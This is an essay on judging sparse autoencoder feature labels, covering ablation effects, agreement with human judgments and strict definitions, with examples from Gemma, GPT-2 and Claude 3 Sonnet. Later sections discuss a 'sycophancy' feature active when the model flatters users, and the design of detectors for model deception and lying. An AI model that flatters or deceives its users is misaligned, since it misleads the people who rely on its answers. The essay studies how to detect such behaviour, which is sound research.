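A label can be right about when a feature fires and still not help predict what the model will do if the feature is removed. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains this by treating a feature as two sets of weights. The encoder's weights determine when the feature fires, and the decoder's weights determine what it adds to the model's activations when it does. Most labels come from passages where the feature fires, so they describe only the encoder's role.

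Liu and Deng read the decoder's part directly, by calculating which next words a feature makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top words were "trust", "distrust", "mistrust" and close variants. They then tested 100 features per layer, in several layers of two models, whose top words formed a coherent group. For each feature, they took the passage where it was most active, set the feature to zero and measured how much the model's score for the top word changed. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, the change was larger than when they zeroed a comparable feature without a coherent group of words.

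This is good evidence that you can learn something about a feature's effects from the weights. It doesn't show that the effects are as simple as a list of words suggests, because Liu and Deng used one passage per feature and compared only the size of the changes, not whether the word became less likely. In the two Gemma models, only about a quarter of the features had a coherent group of words, by a threshold Liu and Deng chose themselves.

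Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different contexts. Each removal changes the model's scores for all possible next words, and they treated this set of changes as an arrow. To see whether a feature's arrows point the same way, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

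Here $\Delta_i$ is the arrow in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. The result is 1 if removing the feature always has the same kind of effect, and about 0 if the effects are unrelated. Consistent effects were rare. Features related to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied within a few directions. The effects were mostly scattered for features related to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

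The scattered features still affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to search the prompt for the right label for a list of random words. Removing nine of these features together cut its accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94 per cent.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and causally important without being a reliable way to steer a model. That seems right, but effects that vary between contexts can still be predictable. Suppose a feature helps the model copy whatever word followed the same phrase earlier. Removing the feature makes "enlarged" less likely in one text and "apple" less likely in another. A reader could predict both effects from the label "copies the word that came next last time". A fair test of a label is therefore whether someone who has read it can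 predict the feature's effect in each context, not whether the effect is always the same.

A large effect is no substitute for such a prediction. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one hurt the model's performance. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point. This happens because a few enormous activations make most of the variation lie in one direction. Each autoencoder rebuilds this direction from a different set of features, whose other contributions cancel out. Removing one feature upsets this balance and badly hurts performance, even though the feature may have no describable job. With one pair of language models, labels for GPT-2's 100 most important features did no better than guessing, even on the easier test.

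A label can also meet one standard and fail another. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". When researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about that bridge, as the label would lead us to expect. But other bridges can also activate the feature. The label is good enough for someone who wants to change Claude's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to count mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

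### Agreement as good as that between people

We could ask whether a feature matches people's judgments about as well as people match one another's, rather than whether its label is precise. This standard is the closest to the argument from human concepts, because it requires no more of a feature than people achieve. It works only if we score clear and borderline cases separately.

Suppose a researcher collects 300 texts, each about one object, and asks a large group of people whether each text mentions furniture. A hundred texts are about clear members, such as chairs, and 98 per cent of people say yes to each. A hundred are about borderline cases, such as bookends, and people are evenly divided. The rest are about clear non-members, such as cucumbers, and 2 per cent say yes. If a share $p$ of people say yes to a text, two people chosen at random agree about it with probability

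$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For the chairs, that is 0.9604 + 0.0004, or about 96 per cent. If a feature fires on a text, it agrees with the people who said yes, and otherwise with those who said no. Here are the results for two invented features, both with the label "furniture":

| Texts | Two people agree | A fires on | A agrees with a person | B fires on | B agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
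| Clear members | 96% | 96 of 100 | 94% | 70 of 100 | 69% |
| Borderline cases | 50% | 30 of 100 | 50% | 30 of 100 | 50% |
| Clear non-members | 96% | 3 of 100 | 95% | 3 of 100 | 95% |
| All texts | 81% | 129 of 300 | 80% | 103 of 300 | 71% |

Feature A matches people's judgments almost as closely as those judgments match one another. Its label is vague, but so is everyone's concept of furniture, and the researcher has no good reason to reject the label. Feature B misses 30 of the 100 clear members. The vagueness of "furniture" doesn't explain this, because people rarely disagree about those texts. On the clear cases alone, the label's precision is 0.96 for A and 0.70 for B.

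The overall figures make B look better than it is, and the effect would be greater if the researcher had chosen mostly difficult items, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did. With 200 borderline texts, 50 clear members and 50 clear non-members, two people would agree 65 per cent of the time and B would agree with a person 61 per cent of the time, but B would still miss three in ten of the clear members.

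People are evenly divided over every text in the borderline band, so any feature, including these two, would agree with exactly half of them. That band therefore can't count for or against a label. In a real test, some borderline items would get more yes answers than others, and the researcher could check whether the feature fires more often, or more strongly, on those items.

A label could meet this standard just by being vague. If people disagreed about every text, as they might with the label "important things", a feature with no pattern at all could match their level of agreement. A label should therefore also have plenty of clear cases, and its users should know roughly where the borderline ones are.

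A feature can exceed the level of agreement between people. If it always matched the majority's judgement, it would agree with a person about chairs 98 per cent of the time, slightly more often than another person would. Human agreement is also a sensible standard only if the label is an everyday concept. For a feature that follows a pattern people have no word for, researchers would have to test whether people who read its description agree about what fits.

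### A precise answer to the wrong question

A label could pass all of these tests and still mislead readers about what the feature is. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses another feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled "sycophancy", that is active when the model is being sycophantic. He points out that one can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even without having it. For example, a courtier who flatters the king out of habit may never think of this as flattery.

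Even if the feature fired exactly when Claude flatters someone, we would not know whether Claude represents what it is doing as flattery. The feature might correspond to a concept, or to a tendency in the model's behaviour. A more precise definition of "sycophancy" would not help, because it would only clarify which replies are sycophantic.

It might help to test whether the feature also fires when the model reads about a flatterer in a novel. If it does, it probably has something to do with the concept of flattery. If it fires only when the model itself is flattering a user, "the model is flattering the user" would be a better label. Neither result would show that the model aims to flatter.

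Chalmers points out that if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know which, the model may have it as a goal or may merely be considering it as a possibility. So even if the labels "killing" and "humans" are both accurate, someone deciding whether the model is safe would still lack the most important information.

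A label should make clear what kind of claim it is. The label "deception" could mean that a text is about deception, that the model is deceiving someone, or that the model intends to deceive. Each claim needs different evidence, and a score based on which texts make a feature fire mostly supports claims about the texts.

### Where strict definitions are worth having

Researchers need not give up definitions. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers who want to detect lying and deception need precise definitions of them, because otherwise they may study the wrong thing. On a standard philosophical view, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. To lie is to assert something false that one doesn't believe. A novelist, an actor and someone who is mistaken all say false things without lying. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without saying anything.

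A detector for false statements would therefore flag fiction and honest mistakes, and it would miss deception that involves no false statement. If its label were "lying", its developers might not notice either problem until it had led them to a bad decision. They could see at once which cases to test if they had the definitions.

These definitions are somewhat vague too, because they depend on belief and intention, and it is controversial whether language models have either. Williams and colleagues describe work by two philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who list four requirements for a model's internal state to count as a belief and say that a state can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. If so, there may be borderline cases of lying too. We could avoid the problem by counting any model that persistently misleads its users as deceptive, whatever its internal states, but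 then there would be much less reason to use a detector that examines those states.

A definition with a vague term is still useful because researchers can see from it what they need to find out. They can also decide how to treat doubtful cases, such as whether role-play counts as lying, before they test anything. If they wait until they have seen what a feature does, they can protect almost any label from refutation. Barez and colleagues report growing demands for interpretability research to make claims that others can refute and reproduce.

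A strict definition of deception specifies what a detector should find. It doesn't describe any feature, and even the closest feature may miss many cases. Researchers can keep the definition strict, measure how far the feature departs from it, and decide whether the errors are acceptable. Loosening the definition to fit the feature would raise the detector's score without making it any better at finding deception.

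The same distinction applies where definitions are easy. "Words beginning with b" is precise, but it is a poor description of a feature that also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". "Words with a b near the start" is vaguer but more accurate, so a researcher describing the feature should prefer it. A researcher who needs to find words beginning with b should keep the strict definition and look for a better detector.
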